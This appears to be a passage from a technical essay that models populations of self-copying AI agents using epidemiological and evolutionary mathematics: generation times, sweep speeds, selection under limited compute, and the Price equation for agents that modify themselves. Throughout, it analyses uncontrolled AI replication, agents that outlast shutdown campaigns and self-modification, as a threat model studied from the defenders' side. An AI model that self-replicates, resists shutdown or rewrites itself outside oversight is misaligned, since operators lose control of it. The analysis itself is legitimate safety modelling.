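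The weighting method does not give a reliable estimate of T_C for the eight agents. Of their seven copies, four had a parent aged one hour, two had a parent aged two hours and one had a parent aged three hours. The weights are 2, 4 and 8, so each age counts equally and the corrected mean is two hours. By hour 10 the corrected mean is 5.5 hours, the same as the estimate from the founder alone. The correction removes the effect of growth but cannot account for copies made at ages that no agent has reached. In the simulated outbreaks, people were infectious for five days on average, so the longest intervals soon appeared in the data. Agents that do not die can always produce longer intervals than those recorded so far.

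Even a complete record can mislead if conditions changed while it was being made. Champredon and Dushoff show that forward intervals shorten in the middle of an epidemic, when infectors run out of people to infect. Agents that run out of compute would show a similar pattern. If identical immortal agents copy once a day until their compute fills up on day 14, the founder's copies have a mean parent age of about seven days. Copies made by agents that started on day 13 have a mean parent age of half a day, because those agents had only one day to copy before the compute ran out.

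Control measures also shorten the measured generation interval. In *The unmitigated profile of COVID-19 infectiousness*, Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2022) used 77 pairs of cases from the start of the pandemic in China, before most people changed their behaviour, and corrected for the epidemic's growth. Their median generation interval was 7.9 days, against 5.4 to 5.8 days in earlier work. When they included infectors who fell ill as late as 21 January 2020, the median dropped below six days, so much of the gap came from control measures.

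### Other delays, and missing parents

Growth distorts any delay measured backward from its end, as Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*. They concluded that such distortions had made early estimates of R0 for COVID-19 in China outside Hubei province too low by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

The age of agents at shutdown is one such delay. Suppose agents copy once a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.01 per day, so they run for 100 days on average. If shutdown does not depend on age, the agents that stop today are a random sample of the running population, whose mean age is one day. Averaging the ages in the shutdown log would therefore give an average lifetime of one day instead of 100. Dividing the number of shutdowns by the total time that agents have run gives the correct shutdown rate.

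Defenders may know only when they found each agent, not when it started. Epidemiologists have the same problem, since they usually know when symptoms began but not when infection occurred. Suppose immortal agents copy once a day, and defenders find each one after a random delay of two days on average, without stopping it. Because most agents are new, those found today started only 16 hours ago on average. Their parents started a day before that, and defenders find the parents two days after they start, on average. Defenders therefore find a parent about eight hours after its copy, on average, so the mean interval from the parent's discovery to the copy's is minus eight hours, although T is one day.

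The parent may also be uncertain. In the Ebola data that Britton and Scalia Tomba used, about three quarters of the traced patients had more than one possible infector. Always choosing the most recent candidate makes intervals too short. Using only cases with a single candidate also makes them too short, because a long interval leaves more time for other contacts. In their example, using only those cases cut the mean from 15.3 days to 12.

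In the record of eight agents, any of four agents could have made each of the four copies that started at hour 3. Attributing all four copies to the youngest candidates gives a mean parent age of one hour, and attributing them all to the founder gives three hours. Choosing among the candidates at random gives the correct 1.75 hours on average, but only because all the agents copy equally fast.

### When a few agents make most of the copies

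Some agents can make more copies than others without copying faster. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, a 2010 mathematical study of how computer worms spread, found that half of all infected machines never infect another. In a large outbreak, a quarter infect one machine, an eighth infect two, and so on. The eight agents show nearly the same pattern: four have made no copies, two have made one, one has made two and the founder has made three. In a large population of this kind, an eighth of the agents have made half of all the copies because they started earlier.

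Real differences in copying rate affect how an analyst should sample. Suppose that one new agent in 100, chosen at random, copies itself 100 times a day, while the others copy themselves once a day, and no agent ever stops copying. The population grows at 1.99 per day, the average copying rate, and T is about 12 hours. The fast agents make about half of all copies. An analyst who picks 50 agents at random has about a 60% chance of missing every fast one and so estimating T at a full day. Picking 50 new copies and tracing their parents avoids this, because about half of those parents will be fast agents.

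### Coarse time steps

Logs may record ages only by the day or the week. Buescu and Oliveira (2026), in *Temporal invariance of evolutionary entropy and comparative demographic analysis*, proved in October that grouping ages into wider classes leaves T unchanged if the record keeps two figures for each class: its share of the copies and the mean age of the parents in it. For example, the four newest agents in the record of eight can be split into three whose parents were one or two hours old, with a mean of 4/3 hours, and one whose parent was three hours old. The result is the same as before:

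3/4 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75 hours

If the record keeps only the shares, an analyst has to guess the ages within each class. Buescu and Oliveira show that using the midpoint of each class gives an error of at most half the class width. Their formulas for constant rates also cover using the start of each class. For agents that copy on average once a day at random times, whose T is one day, daily classes give 1.08 days with midpoints and 0.58 days with class starts. Weekly classes give 3.5 days with midpoints and nine minutes with class starts.

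Records that keep only population counts lose more, because they don't show which agent made each copy. The analyst is left with the earlier one-class formula, which divides the growth factor per step by the copies per agent. An analyst who counts the example population only at the start and after three hours sees one agent become eight, and gets a T of 8/7 of a step, or 3.4 hours. The formula treats all seven new agents as the founder's copies, when the founder made only three. With one count a day, T comes to 24 hours, 12 times the true value. Buescu and Oliveira's result does not prevent this error, because it applies to two descriptions of the same process, and a model in which the founder makes all seven copies is a different process.

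### Which measure a growing population can supply

T is the only one of the three measures that an analyst can estimate while the population is still growing without making assumptions about the rest of the agents' lives. The estimate requires the start times of a sample of recent copies and of their parents. Kollepara, Poletto and Miller (2026), in *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times*, found that backward intervals keep a stable distribution throughout exponential growth, even when some people have many more contacts than others. An analyst can therefore combine copies made on different days. If rates are constant, the standard deviation of parents' ages is about equal to their mean, so 100 independent copies give T to within about 10%, and 10,000 give it to within about 1%.

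Kollepara and colleagues also note that, in a simple model with constant rates, the backward intervals and the growth rate together reveal how quickly people recover. For agents the equivalent formula is

d = 1/T − r

In principle this gives T_C (1/d) before many agents have stopped, but it depends heavily on the assumption of constant rates. For the agents that copy every hour on a fixed schedule, it gives an impossible shutdown rate of −0.19 per hour.

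Calculating T_C from T and the growth rate also becomes unreliable when agents rarely stop, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the true shutdown rate is 0.01 per day, T is one day, T_C is 100 days and the growth rate is known exactly. An estimate of T that is 1% too short then gives a T_C of about 50 days, and one that is 1% too long gives about 28 years.

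## How fast a better variant spreads

Biologists often use an estimate of T to convert days into generations, then predict how quickly natural selection will replace one type of organism with a better one. For agents, part of that prediction does not require a generation time, and the rest depends on which generation time the analyst uses.

### Selection per day

Suppose a population consists of a variant and an established type, and every copy is of the same type as its parent. The variant's growth-rate advantage, Δr, is its growth rate minus that of the established type. If both types grow at constant rates, the ratio of the variant's numbers to the established type's changes by a factor of e^(Δr) per unit time. This ratio equals the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the variant's share of the population, so the natural logarithm of the odds rises by Δr per unit time.

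At a share of 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. The logarithm rises by 2 ln 99, or 9.19, between the two, so

time from 1% to 99% = 9.19 / Δr

A variant whose growth rate is 0.1 per day higher than that of the rest of the population takes 92 days to sweep, meaning to rise from 1% to 99% of the population. Before that, it takes about 92 days to rise from one in a million to 1%.

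Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, recommends measuring Δr directly from a mixture of the two types. For example, if a variant's share rises from 2% to 5% in ten days, Δr is 0.095 per day. This method requires no record of start times or parents, but the result applies to other population sizes and mixtures only if Δr doesn't depend on them.

In a population that spreads freely, a 92-day sweep could never finish, because at a growth rate of 0.999 per day the population would multiply by about 10^40 in that time. Random shutdowns could keep the numbers down without changing Δr, because they lower both growth rates equally. Without such shutdowns, the sweep stops when compute runs out. Growth from N0 agents to K agents takes ln(K/N0)/r days, so the variant's log odds rise by about (Δr/r) × ln(K/N0) in total. If 100 agents, one of them a variant that copies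 10% faster, grow to a limit of one million, this takes about nine days, and the variant's expected share rises from 1% to only 2.5%.

### Selection per generation

Population geneticists usually state an advantage per generation, as a selection coefficient, s. For small advantages, Öcal and Stumpf give

s ≈ Δr × generation length

where the generation length is T, the mean along surviving lineages. Chevin uses the same conversion to compare organisms that live at different speeds. A sweep takes 9.19/s generations, and multiplying by the generation length gives 9.19/Δr again. The length cancels, so any measure of generation time works, as both counts did earlier, if s comes from the same measure.

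The table shows this for agents that copy themselves once a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.001 per day. A variant that copies 10% faster grows at 1.099 per day instead of 0.999, so Δr is 0.1. The last column shows the result of assuming that copying 10% faster means s = 0.1, whatever the generation length.

| Generation length | Days | Matching s | Sweep with matching s | Sweep with s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
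| T, parent-survives count | 1 | 0.1 | 92 days | 92 days |
| T, parent-replaced count | 0.5 | 0.05 | 92 days | 46 days |
| Doubling time | 0.69 | 0.069 | 92 days | 64 days |
| T_R | 6.91 | 0.69 | 92 days | 635 days |
| T_C | 1,000 | 100 | 92 days | 252 years |

T_R depends on R0, and the variant's R0 is 10% higher (1,100 instead of 1,000). But the variant also has a shorter T_R, 6.37 days instead of 6.91, so counting only the 10% per T_R leaves out most of its advantage.

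Öcal and Stumpf separate the two sources of advantage:

s ≈ (average relative change in number of offspring) − r × (average change in generation length)

Both averages are taken along surviving lineages. In the parent-survives count, the variant makes 10% more copies at every age with the same timing, so s is 0.1. In the parent-replaced count, R0 stays close to 2 however fast these agents copy, so the advantage comes almost entirely from timing. The intervals average half a day, and the variant shortens them by 10%, or 0.05 days. At a growth rate of about 1 per day, that gives an s of 0.05.

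Biologists make similar errors. Chevin criticises the habit of dividing a mutant's growth rate by the established type's and treating the excess over 1 as s. For cells that split in two and rarely die, this overstates selection per generation by a factor of 1.44. Six of the nine articles he checked reported only such ratios, so readers could not work out the speed of selection. For agents, a rise in the shutdown rate from 0.001 to 0.9 per day would increase the advantage calculated this way from 10% to 100%, but the sweep would still take 92 days.

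Disagreement about generation length also leads to different estimates of how fast a variant spreads. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* notes that one study of malaria parasites assumed six generations a year and another assumed two. With an s of 0.1, a sweep would take 15 years under the first assumption and 46 under the second. The paper therefore recommends reporting selection per year.

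### What faster copying and a quicker start are worth

The match between T and the 10% holds for any copying schedule. Suppose a variant makes 1 + ε times as many copies at every age, where ε is small. Its growth rate, r + Δr, must satisfy the Euler–Lotka equation:

(1 + ε) ∫ e^(−(r+Δr)x) l(x) m(x) dx = 1

When Δr is small, e^(−Δr·x) is close to 1 − Δr·x. The integral then has two parts. The first is the established type's own Euler–Lotka integral, which equals 1, and the second is Δr times the integral that defines T. The equation becomes (1 + ε)(1 − Δr·T) ≈ 1, which gives

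Δr ≈ ε / T

In matrix models this result is known as Lebreton's formula. Bienvenu and Legendre extended it from models with age classes to nearly all matrix models. They also showed that raising survival in every time step by a small proportion raises growth per step by (1 − 1/T) times that proportion. They conclude that selection should act more strongly on reproduction in short-lived species and on adult survival in long-lived ones.

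That conclusion needs care when applied to agents that almost never stop, because their survival can improve only slightly. If the shutdown rate is 0.001 per day, a variant that never stops has an infinite R0 but grows only 0.001 per day faster, so it would take 25 years to sweep the population.

A shorter start-up time also helps. If a variant makes all its copies a time δ earlier, each copy counts e^(rδ) times as much in the Euler–Lotka equation. For a small δ, this is like making a fraction rδ more copies, so

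Δr ≈ rδ / T

For agents that start up in one day and then copy once a day, the growth rate r is 0.567 per day and the generation time T is 2.76 days. Cutting 2.4 hours from the start-up time adds about 0.02 per day to r, while copying 10% faster adds about 0.035. T appears in both formulas, so it isn't needed to compare the two improvements. Copying 10% faster increases growth as much as starting 0.1/r days sooner, which is about 4.2 hours. Öcal and Stumpf describe the growth rate as the conversion factor between numbers of offspring and time. When growth is close to zero, starting sooner adds very little to it, apart from lowering the risk of a shutdown before the first copy.

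When agents copy on a fixed schedule, "copying 10% faster" can mean either making more copies each time or copying more often. Suppose immortal agents copy every 50 minutes. A variant that makes 10% more copies each time, for instance because one attempt in ten produces two, sweeps the population in about 6.5 days. A variant that copies 11 times in the time the others copy 10 times sweeps it in 4.6 days.

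Both rules are approximations for small changes. If agents with a one-day start-up time doubled their copying rate, the 1/T rule would predict an advantage of 0.36 per day, but the true figure is 0.29.

### Faults that appear late in life

In 1966 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how strongly selection acts on a change that affects only one age. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, explains that Hamilton treated the growth rate as fitness, assumed that the population could grow without limit, and calculated how r responds to small changes at each age. A small rise in the copying rate around age a changes r in proportion to

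e^(−ra) l(a) / T

and a small rise in the shutdown rate around age a changes it in proportion to

−(1/T) ∫ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx, with the integral running from age a upwards

This integral is the share of copies starting now whose parents are older than a. With constant rates it equals e^(−ba), so a fault that appears only at age x has e^(−bx) times the weight of a fault present from the start.

Selection against a fault weakens very quickly as the age at which it acts increases. Suppose that agents copy themselves once a day and would run forever, except that a fault stops every agent at a certain age. A variant without the fault would sweep the population in 45 days if the fault stops agents at age two days, and in 3.6 years if it stops them at five days. The sweep would take about 550 years if the fault acts at ten days, and about 12 million years if it acts at 20 days.

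Selection weakens with age even in a population where nothing dies, and adding the same death rate at every age does not change its strength. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016) show this in *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age*. Their result contradicts a common explanation of ageing in animals, which is that selection weakens with age because few individuals survive to be old. They calculate the strength of selection on mortality at each age by multiplying that age's share of the population by its reproductive value. If copying and death rates do not change with age, an old agent can expect to make as many further copies as a new one, so its reproductive value is the same. Selection on old agents is then weaker only because new agents outnumber them.

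Selection could therefore eliminate immortality. Suppose a variant copies 10% faster than an immortal type but always breaks down at five days old. If copying is never blocked, the variant displaces the immortal type in 96 days, only about four days later than if it never broke down.

Giaimo points out that other ways of measuring the force of selection do not always show the decline with age that Hamilton found. Bahry (2022), in *Senescence, trait parameterization and (st)age-specific forces of selection*, explains that Hamilton implicitly assumed that genes multiply the probability of surviving, whereas other measures are based on the assumption that they add to it. The two assumptions give nearly the same result for agents whose chance of surviving each day is close to 1 at every age.

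Growth matters much more. The b in e^(−bx) is the rate at which agents actually copy, which is only 0.01 per day in a full population where one agent in a hundred stops each day. A fault that appears at age ten days has 90% of full weight, and one that appears at 100 days has 37%. In a full population, selection against late faults would be strong relative to selection on young agents, but all selection there is slow.

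### Selection in a full population

Suppose a million agents fill the available compute. Agents are shut down at a rate of 0.01 per day, and a randomly chosen agent copies itself into each empty place. Agents of a new variant are each 10% more likely to be chosen than other agents. While the variant is rare, its numbers rise by 1.1% a day through copying and fall by 1% a day through shutdowns, so Δr is 0.001 per day. This advantage shrinks slightly as the variant becomes common, because its agents increasingly compete with each other. The sweep takes about 26 years.

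Once the compute is full, a better variant can spread only as fast as other agents shut down and free up places. At a shutdown rate of 0.001 per day, the same sweep takes 264 years, and at 0.5 per day it takes about 190 days. If no agent ever stops, the variant keeps the share it had when the compute filled up. The removal campaigns discussed earlier, which shorten generations in a full population, would also speed up selection among the agents that remain.

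A full population may also favor a different kind of variant than a freely growing one. Let c be the rate at which an agent would copy if compute were free, and let φ be the fraction of those copies that find a place. A type then grows at the rate φc − d. The established type's numbers are constant, so φ equals its d/c, or 1/R0, where R0 is its value in free growth. A rare variant increases only if its own c/d is higher. Selection in a full population therefore favors the type with the highest R0, rather than the type with the highest r, as it does in free growth.

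Growth rate and R0 can rank two types differently. Suppose the established type copies once a day and has a shutdown rate of 0.01 per day, and a variant copies twice a day but has a shutdown rate of 0.05, perhaps because faster copying attracts attention. In free growth, the variant's growth rate is higher by 0.96 per day, but its R0 is 40, against 100 for the established type. In a full population, φ, the factor by which crowding reduces copying, is 0.01, and the variant's numbers fall by 3% a day.

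This result assumes that a shortage of places limits copying. Operators could instead let every copy start and hold the population at a million by shutting down agents at random. This would reduce every type's growth rate by the same amount, so the type with the highest r would win. A variant that copies 10% faster than once a day would then sweep in 92 days. According to Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, whether r or lifetime reproduction better predicts a successful invasion depends on the stage of life at which crowding acts. Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater (2024), in *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution*, found that when a population adapts while declining, its generation time changes with its size, and adaptation can speed up or slow down depending on how competition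 and stress affect births and deaths.

Chance also has more influence in a full population. With constant rates, a single new variant's lineage survives with probability 1 − d/b, where b is the variant's copying rate. In a freely growing population with b at 1 per day and d at 0.001 per day, nearly every variant survives, including many harmful ones. In a full population, a variant that is 10% more likely to win each place has only a 9% chance of surviving. Smith and colleagues therefore use differences in r to predict how a variant's share changes over time, and lifetime reproduction and its variance to predict whether a rare variant survives its first generations.

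### Equal R0 and different generation times

In a full population, selection favours neither of two types with the same R0, even if one has much longer generations. Verin, Bourg and colleagues (2015), in *The biased evolution of generation time*, modelled organisms that either breed once and die or survive to breed again. When all had the same lifetime number of offspring, no strategy had a selective advantage.

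Over a long period, however, slow strategies became the most common outcome. A population of slow breeders produces fewer offspring per year, and therefore fewer mutants, so it lasts longer before a mutant replaces it. The team calls this turnover bias. In their calculation, populations whose adults bred more than twice on average accounted for about 86% of outcomes.

Weak selection can cancel the bias. In a population of 1,000, an advantage of about 0.0012 made breeding once as likely to evolve as a strategy whose adults survive each season with a probability of 0.9. The paper's formula gives an equivalent advantage of about one in a million for a population of a million, so the bias would be negligible in most large agent populations. The bias also depends on surviving parents staying the same, and agents that change while they run would not.

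Repeated purges have the opposite effect and can strongly favour fast types. Smith and colleagues note that after a disturbance kills many individuals, selection favours types with higher birth and death rates, even when b/d is the same. Suppose one type copies once a day and has a shutdown rate of 0.01 per day, and another has double both rates. Neither gains on the other while all the compute is in use. If operators switch off 90% of agents at random, the faster type's expected share rises from 1% to 8.5% during the regrowth. After six such purges it makes up about 99% of the population.

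### Old agents that keep their places

Long-lived individuals can also slow selection by reintroducing old types. *Rapid evolution in response to introduced predators I* examined water fleas in Sierra Nevada lakes after people had introduced fish. Body size and the timing of reproduction changed several to ten times more slowly than in a comparable study of guppies in Trinidad. One possible cause is the bank of dormant eggs in the lake sediment, which keeps adding genotypes from before selection began or from its early stages. Weaker selection could also explain the difference, as could most of the change having happened soon after the fish arrived, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the eggs. Dormant microbial cells likewise form a reservoir of genetic diversity, according to *Evolution with a seed bank* (Shoemaker and Lennon, 2018).

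Agents that never stop could have a larger effect, because they keep copying. Suppose a fraction f of the agents in a full population run on machines that nobody ever switches off, and all of these agents are of the established type. Places open only on the other machines, but every agent competes to fill them. While a variant that copies 10% more readily than the established type is rare, it makes an average of 1.1 × (1 − f) new copies for each of its agents that stops. If f is 10%, it makes only 0.99 copies and dies out. To spread, a variant must copy more than 1/(1 − f) times as readily as the established type.

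Protected agents also limit how far a successful variant can spread, because it can never replace them. The calculation assumes that copies of protected agents are not protected, and that protected agents do not change while they run.

### When T predicts the speed of selection

When copying and shutdown rates do not depend on age, a variant that copies 10% faster has an advantage of 0.1 × b(t), where b(t) is the agents' actual copying rate at time t. A line of descent passes through generations at the rate b(t), so the variant's log odds rise by 0.1 per generation. A sweep takes about 92 generations, or a few more when the types compete for places. That is 92 days if agents copy once a day, but about 25 years if copying only replaces the 1% of agents that stop each day. Generations here are measured by T in the parent-survives count. T_R and T_C give the same speed only when the population's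 size is steady.

When a variant differs only in its shutdown rate, Δr is the difference between the two shutdown rates, in both growing and full populations. Generation time, however it is defined, therefore does not predict the speed of selection. A variant with a shutdown rate lower by 0.001 per day takes 25 years to sweep whether agents copy themselves every hour or every month.

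## Agents that change while they run

The sweep times above assume that every copy is the same type as its parent and that an agent does not change while it runs. Software agents can break both assumptions. An agent may write a modified copy of itself, and this per-copy change builds up with the number of generations. It may also rewrite its own prompts, tools or memory while it runs and pass the result to its next copy, and this lifetime change builds up with time.

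### Adding up the changes along a line of descent

Let u be the average number of changes that arise each time an agent makes a copy. Let v be the average number of changes per unit time that a running agent makes to itself and passes on to later copies. Trace the ancestry of an agent running today back over a long period t. The line moves from a copy to its parent about t/T times, and each move adds u changes. At every moment the line also lies in some running agent, which adds v changes per unit time whether that agent is an hour old or a year old. The total is ut/T + vt, so changes build up along the line at the rate

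u/T + v

The generation time T must be calculated with the count in which the parent survives, because u applies only to the new copy. The result also assumes that the changes do not affect copying or shutdown. If they did, lines with changes that increase copying or make shutdown less likely would have more descendants today, so tracing back from today's agents would overrepresent those lines.

Suppose agents copy once a day, with u = 0.02 changes per copy and v = 0.05 changes per day. A line then gains 0.07 changes per day. If the agents copy twice as fast, T halves and the total becomes 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 changes per day, so the line changes only 29% faster.

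The difference is greater when all compute is in use. If copying only replaces the 1% of agents that stop each day, T is 100 days and a line gains 0.0502 changes per day, 28% fewer than in free growth. Each generation then carries about five changes instead of 0.07, while selection on copying speed is a hundred times slower.

After 100 days of free growth, the founder itself has about five changes, and the average agent has about seven. Someone who finds the founder still running has therefore not recovered the version its operators started.

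Only the lifetime changes that copies inherit count toward the rate. If a copy inherits a fraction h of its parent's lifetime changes, the rate becomes u/T + hv. For an agent that keeps notes for itself but starts every copy from its original files, h is zero.

### Mutations in long-lived organisms

Biologists use the first term alone when they estimate how fast DNA changes. In *Generation time, life history and the substitution rate of neutral mutations*, Lehtonen and Lanfear (2014) give the rate at which a species accumulates mutations that have no effect on survival or reproduction as K = U/T, where U is the chance per generation that an offspring has a new mutation at a given site in its DNA, and T is the mean age of parents.

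Lehtonen and Lanfear used the formula to explain why mammals with many offspring tend to accumulate mutations faster. In a population of constant size whose adults die at a constant rate, T equals the age at first reproduction plus 1 divided by the rate at which an adult produces surviving offspring. So producing more surviving offspring shortens T and raises K. Maximum lifespan has very little direct effect, as with agents in free growth. They add that T is probably a weaker guide where mutations build up throughout an organism's life (the v term), as they do in plants and male mammals.

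Satake, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with time not growth rate*, estimated such a term in tropical trees in Borneo. They compared DNA from different branches of four trees, all about 44 metres tall. Two were from a slow-growing species and about 256 years old, and two were from a fast-growing species and about 66 years old. The slow growers had 3.7 times as many mutations per metre of growth, but both species gained mutations at nearly the same yearly rate, about eight per ten billion DNA letters. The researchers' model has the same form as the one for agents. If each cell division adds α mutations, time adds β per year, and divisions are τ years apart, the yearly rate is α/τ + β. The data fit best if β is much larger than α/τ. The sample is small, and the researchers had to estimate the trees' ages from trunk diameter because these trees have no annual rings.

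A long generation also raises the rate per generation, which is u + vT. Hanlon, Otto and Aitken (2019), in *Somatic mutations substantially increase the per‐generation mutation rate*, compared the tops and bottoms of 20 old Sitka spruces averaging 76 metres tall. They estimated 27 mutations per billion DNA letters per generation, one of the highest figures then known for any plant, animal or fungus. Per year, however, the spruces accumulate mutations more slowly than the Bornean trees. Agents in a full population would likewise accumulate many changes per generation but few per day.

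The per-copy term can depend on the parent's age. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis remanei*, young and old parents both pass on more mutations than middle-aged parents, according to *Germline mutation rate is elevated in young and old parents*. When the term depends on age, the u in the formula is an average over the parents of the copies being made now. In a freely growing population, old agents make so few of the copies that even a large rise in errors late in life would hardly affect this average.

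### A Price equation for overlapping generations

The rate u/T + v measures how often changes occur, but not whether they make agents better or worse. The Price equation, which George Price formulated in the early 1970s, tracks how the average value of a trait changes.

Let z be any trait that can be expressed as a number, such as a score on a test. An agent with trait z makes b copies per unit time and has a shutdown rate d. While it runs, its trait changes at the rate g, and its copies start with a trait of z + δ on average. All four quantities may differ from agent to agent. If there are N agents with a mean trait of z̄, their traits add up to Nz̄. Each agent adds b(z + δ) per unit time to this total through its copies and g through its own change, and the chance that it stops removes dz. Writing E for the average over all running agents,

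d(Nz̄)/dt = N · E[(b − d)z + bδ + g]

The number of agents changes at the rate N·E(b − d). Expanding the left-hand side, moving the term for population growth to the right and dividing by N leaves

dz̄/dt = Cov(b − d, z) + E(g) + E(bδ)

The covariance, E[(b − d)z] − E(b − d)·z̄, is positive when agents with a high z copy faster or stop less often than others, so the first term is selection. The second term is change within running agents, and the third is change at copying. The derivation uses neither a generation time nor a definition of a generation.

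Suppose the trait is the copying rate itself. Half the agents copy 1.0 times a day, half copy 1.1 times, and none stops. The covariance, which is selection's contribution, is then 0.0025. Suppose also that every agent raises its own rate by 0.001 a day by tuning itself, and that errors make each copy's rate 0.002 lower than its parent's. The third term is the mean copying rate times this error, 1.05 × (−0.002) = −0.0021, which cancels most of the gain from selection. The average copying rate therefore rises by 0.0025 + 0.001 − 0.0021 = 0.0014 per day.

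The usual form of the equation has two terms and describes change over discrete time steps. Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, derive it from births and deaths over a time step of any length. They define an individual's fitness as one plus its number of offspring, minus one if it dies, so an individual that survives without reproducing has a fitness of 1. Their second term combines change in survivors with differences between parent and offspring. Shortening the step towards zero and separating those two parts gives the three terms above.

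Harris uses the two-term form to show that mean fitness can never fall without mutation, because its rate of increase is then proportional to the variance in fitness. Harris argues that this result would not apply to AI systems that design their successors, since a descendant may have little in common with its parent after a single generation. E(bδ) could then be the largest term in the equation above, and it could be positive or negative.

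The equation holds by definition, so it cannot predict anything until someone measures or models its terms. Duthie and Luque note that some researchers consider it trivial for that reason. It does prevent some accounting mistakes. Suppose every agent's score improves by one point a day while it runs, but each copy starts again from the original score. The second term is +1. With constant rates, parents are 1/b days old on average, so copies start 1/b points below their parents, and the third term is b × (−1/b), or −1. The two terms cancel, so the population's average stays the same even though every agent keeps improving.

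Learning can also be mistaken for selection. If old agents score higher and operators shut them down less often, the covariance between score and survival is positive even when all agents are of the same type. *Using evolutionary demography to link life history theory* measures selection through survival at each age as the covariance between survival and a trait among individuals of that age, which removes the effect of age. According to *The evolution of labile traits in sex‐ and age‐structured populations*, Coulson and Tuljapurkar's age-structured Price equation also separates selection at each age from growth within individuals, from differences between parents and offspring, and from shifts in the population's age structure. Ecologists have applied the equation to birthweight in red deer and body mass in Soay sheep.

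### How far frozen agents fall behind

Improvements may also come from outside the population. Suppose a developer keeps improving the agents' software, so that the newest version gains R points per day. Each new copy starts with the newest version, and no agent updates after that. An agent of age x is then Rx points behind, so on average

lag = R × mean age of the running agents

If rates are constant and each agent copies itself once a day, the mean age is one day, so the average agent is one day's progress behind. In a full population where 1% of agents stop each day, the average agent is 100 days' progress behind. If copying stops, the lag grows by one day's progress, R, every day.

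When the age distribution is steady, the population improves at rate R regardless of its copying rate. Faster copying does shorten the lag.

This formula uses the mean age of all running agents, which can differ from T. For the agents that take a day to start up and then copy themselves once a day, T is 2.76 days but the mean age is 1.76 days, because the mean age includes agents that are still starting up.

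Updating running agents shortens the lag most where copying is slow. If each agent switches to the newest version at random times, at rate c, the lag becomes R/(b + c). If agents updated once a week on average, the lag would fall from 100 days to 6.5 in the full population, but only from 1 day to 0.88 in the freely growing one.

### Learning that copies inherit

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI evolution to be fast partly because agents could pass on what they acquire. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much this could matter. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and in each generation the environment rewards only one of them. Individuals that choose the other action leave no offspring. A line whose members all choose the same action dies out the first time that action fails, so the best inherited behaviour is to choose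 each action with the probability that it pays off. If the first action pays off with probability p and individuals choose it with probability f, the line's expected growth per generation falls short of the maximum by

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. They then let p change suddenly and permanently, and ask how quickly the regret disappears. At the moment of change, a small share of the population already has the new best behaviour, and the rest has the old one. The model compares three mechanisms:

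- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a line, and the adapted line has to outgrow the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the other line also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, that line first generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum share ρ. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before.

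The table gives the long-run rate at which regret shrinks and the average number of generations it takes to fall to 1% of its starting value. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories in which p rose from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 was already adapted, λ was 0.1, ρ was 0.5 and n was 1.

| Mechanism | Rate per generation | Value | Generations to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
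| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G_n(ρ) | 0.82 | 6.2 |

Δ is the adapted line's advantage in growth per generation, here 0.081. G_n(ρ) is the average of −ln(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. The factor of 2 appears because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap.

The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are close, but the Darwinian population takes more than six times as long. It spends most of that time waiting for the adapted line to spread, which needs about 114 generations just to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. Inherited learning avoids this wait because the unadapted line itself improves.

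These figures depend on parameters that Lo and Zhao chose. Their ranking of the long-run rates holds only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), or 7.8% here, and the model assumes that learning moves in the right direction. The model also leaves out mutation, which would help the Darwinian population.

### Does the length of a generation matter?

In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation replaces the one before it. For agents that keep running, the conversion from a rate per generation to a rate per day depends on when learning happens.

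Suppose first that agents learn continuously, closing their gap at a rate ℓ per day, and that copies inherit everything their parents have learned. Over a generation of length G, agents close a fraction λ = 1 − e^(−ℓG) of the gap. Regret then shrinks at a rate of −2 ln(1 − λ) = 2ℓG per generation, or 2ℓ per day, which does not depend on G. With ℓ = 0.1, regret shrinks at 0.2 per day whether a generation lasts an hour or 100 days.

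Now suppose that agents learn only at copying, so that each copy starts with a gap smaller than its parent's by a fraction λ and the parent does not change. Leaving selection aside, the third term of the Price equation shows that the average gap shrinks at the rate bλ. With constant rates this equals λ/T, so the rate is inversely proportional to generation time. If λ is 0.1, the rate is 0.1 per day when T is one day and 0.001 per day when T is 100 days.

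This differs slightly from dividing Lo and Zhao's rate by T, which would make the gap shrink at −ln(1 − λ)/T, or 0.105 per day when T is one day. The difference grows with λ. If every copy started with perfect behaviour, the gap would close in one generation under Lo and Zhao's formula. But in a population of agents that copy themselves once a day and keep running, the average gap would shrink by only 63% in the first day, because the untrained parents would remain.

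Search can also lengthen a generation. If an agent tests its variants one after another, each variant delays the next generation. With the parameters in the table, if each variant adds a tenth to the length of a generation, adaptation per day is highest with three variants. A fourth increases adaptation per generation but reduces it per day. Extra variants take no extra time if the agent tests them in parallel. Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of large-scale parallel search.

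### A wrong evaluation target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. Learning and search then move the line towards the evaluator's target as fast as before, and more variants speed this up further. However, the line's regret in the real environment settles above zero.

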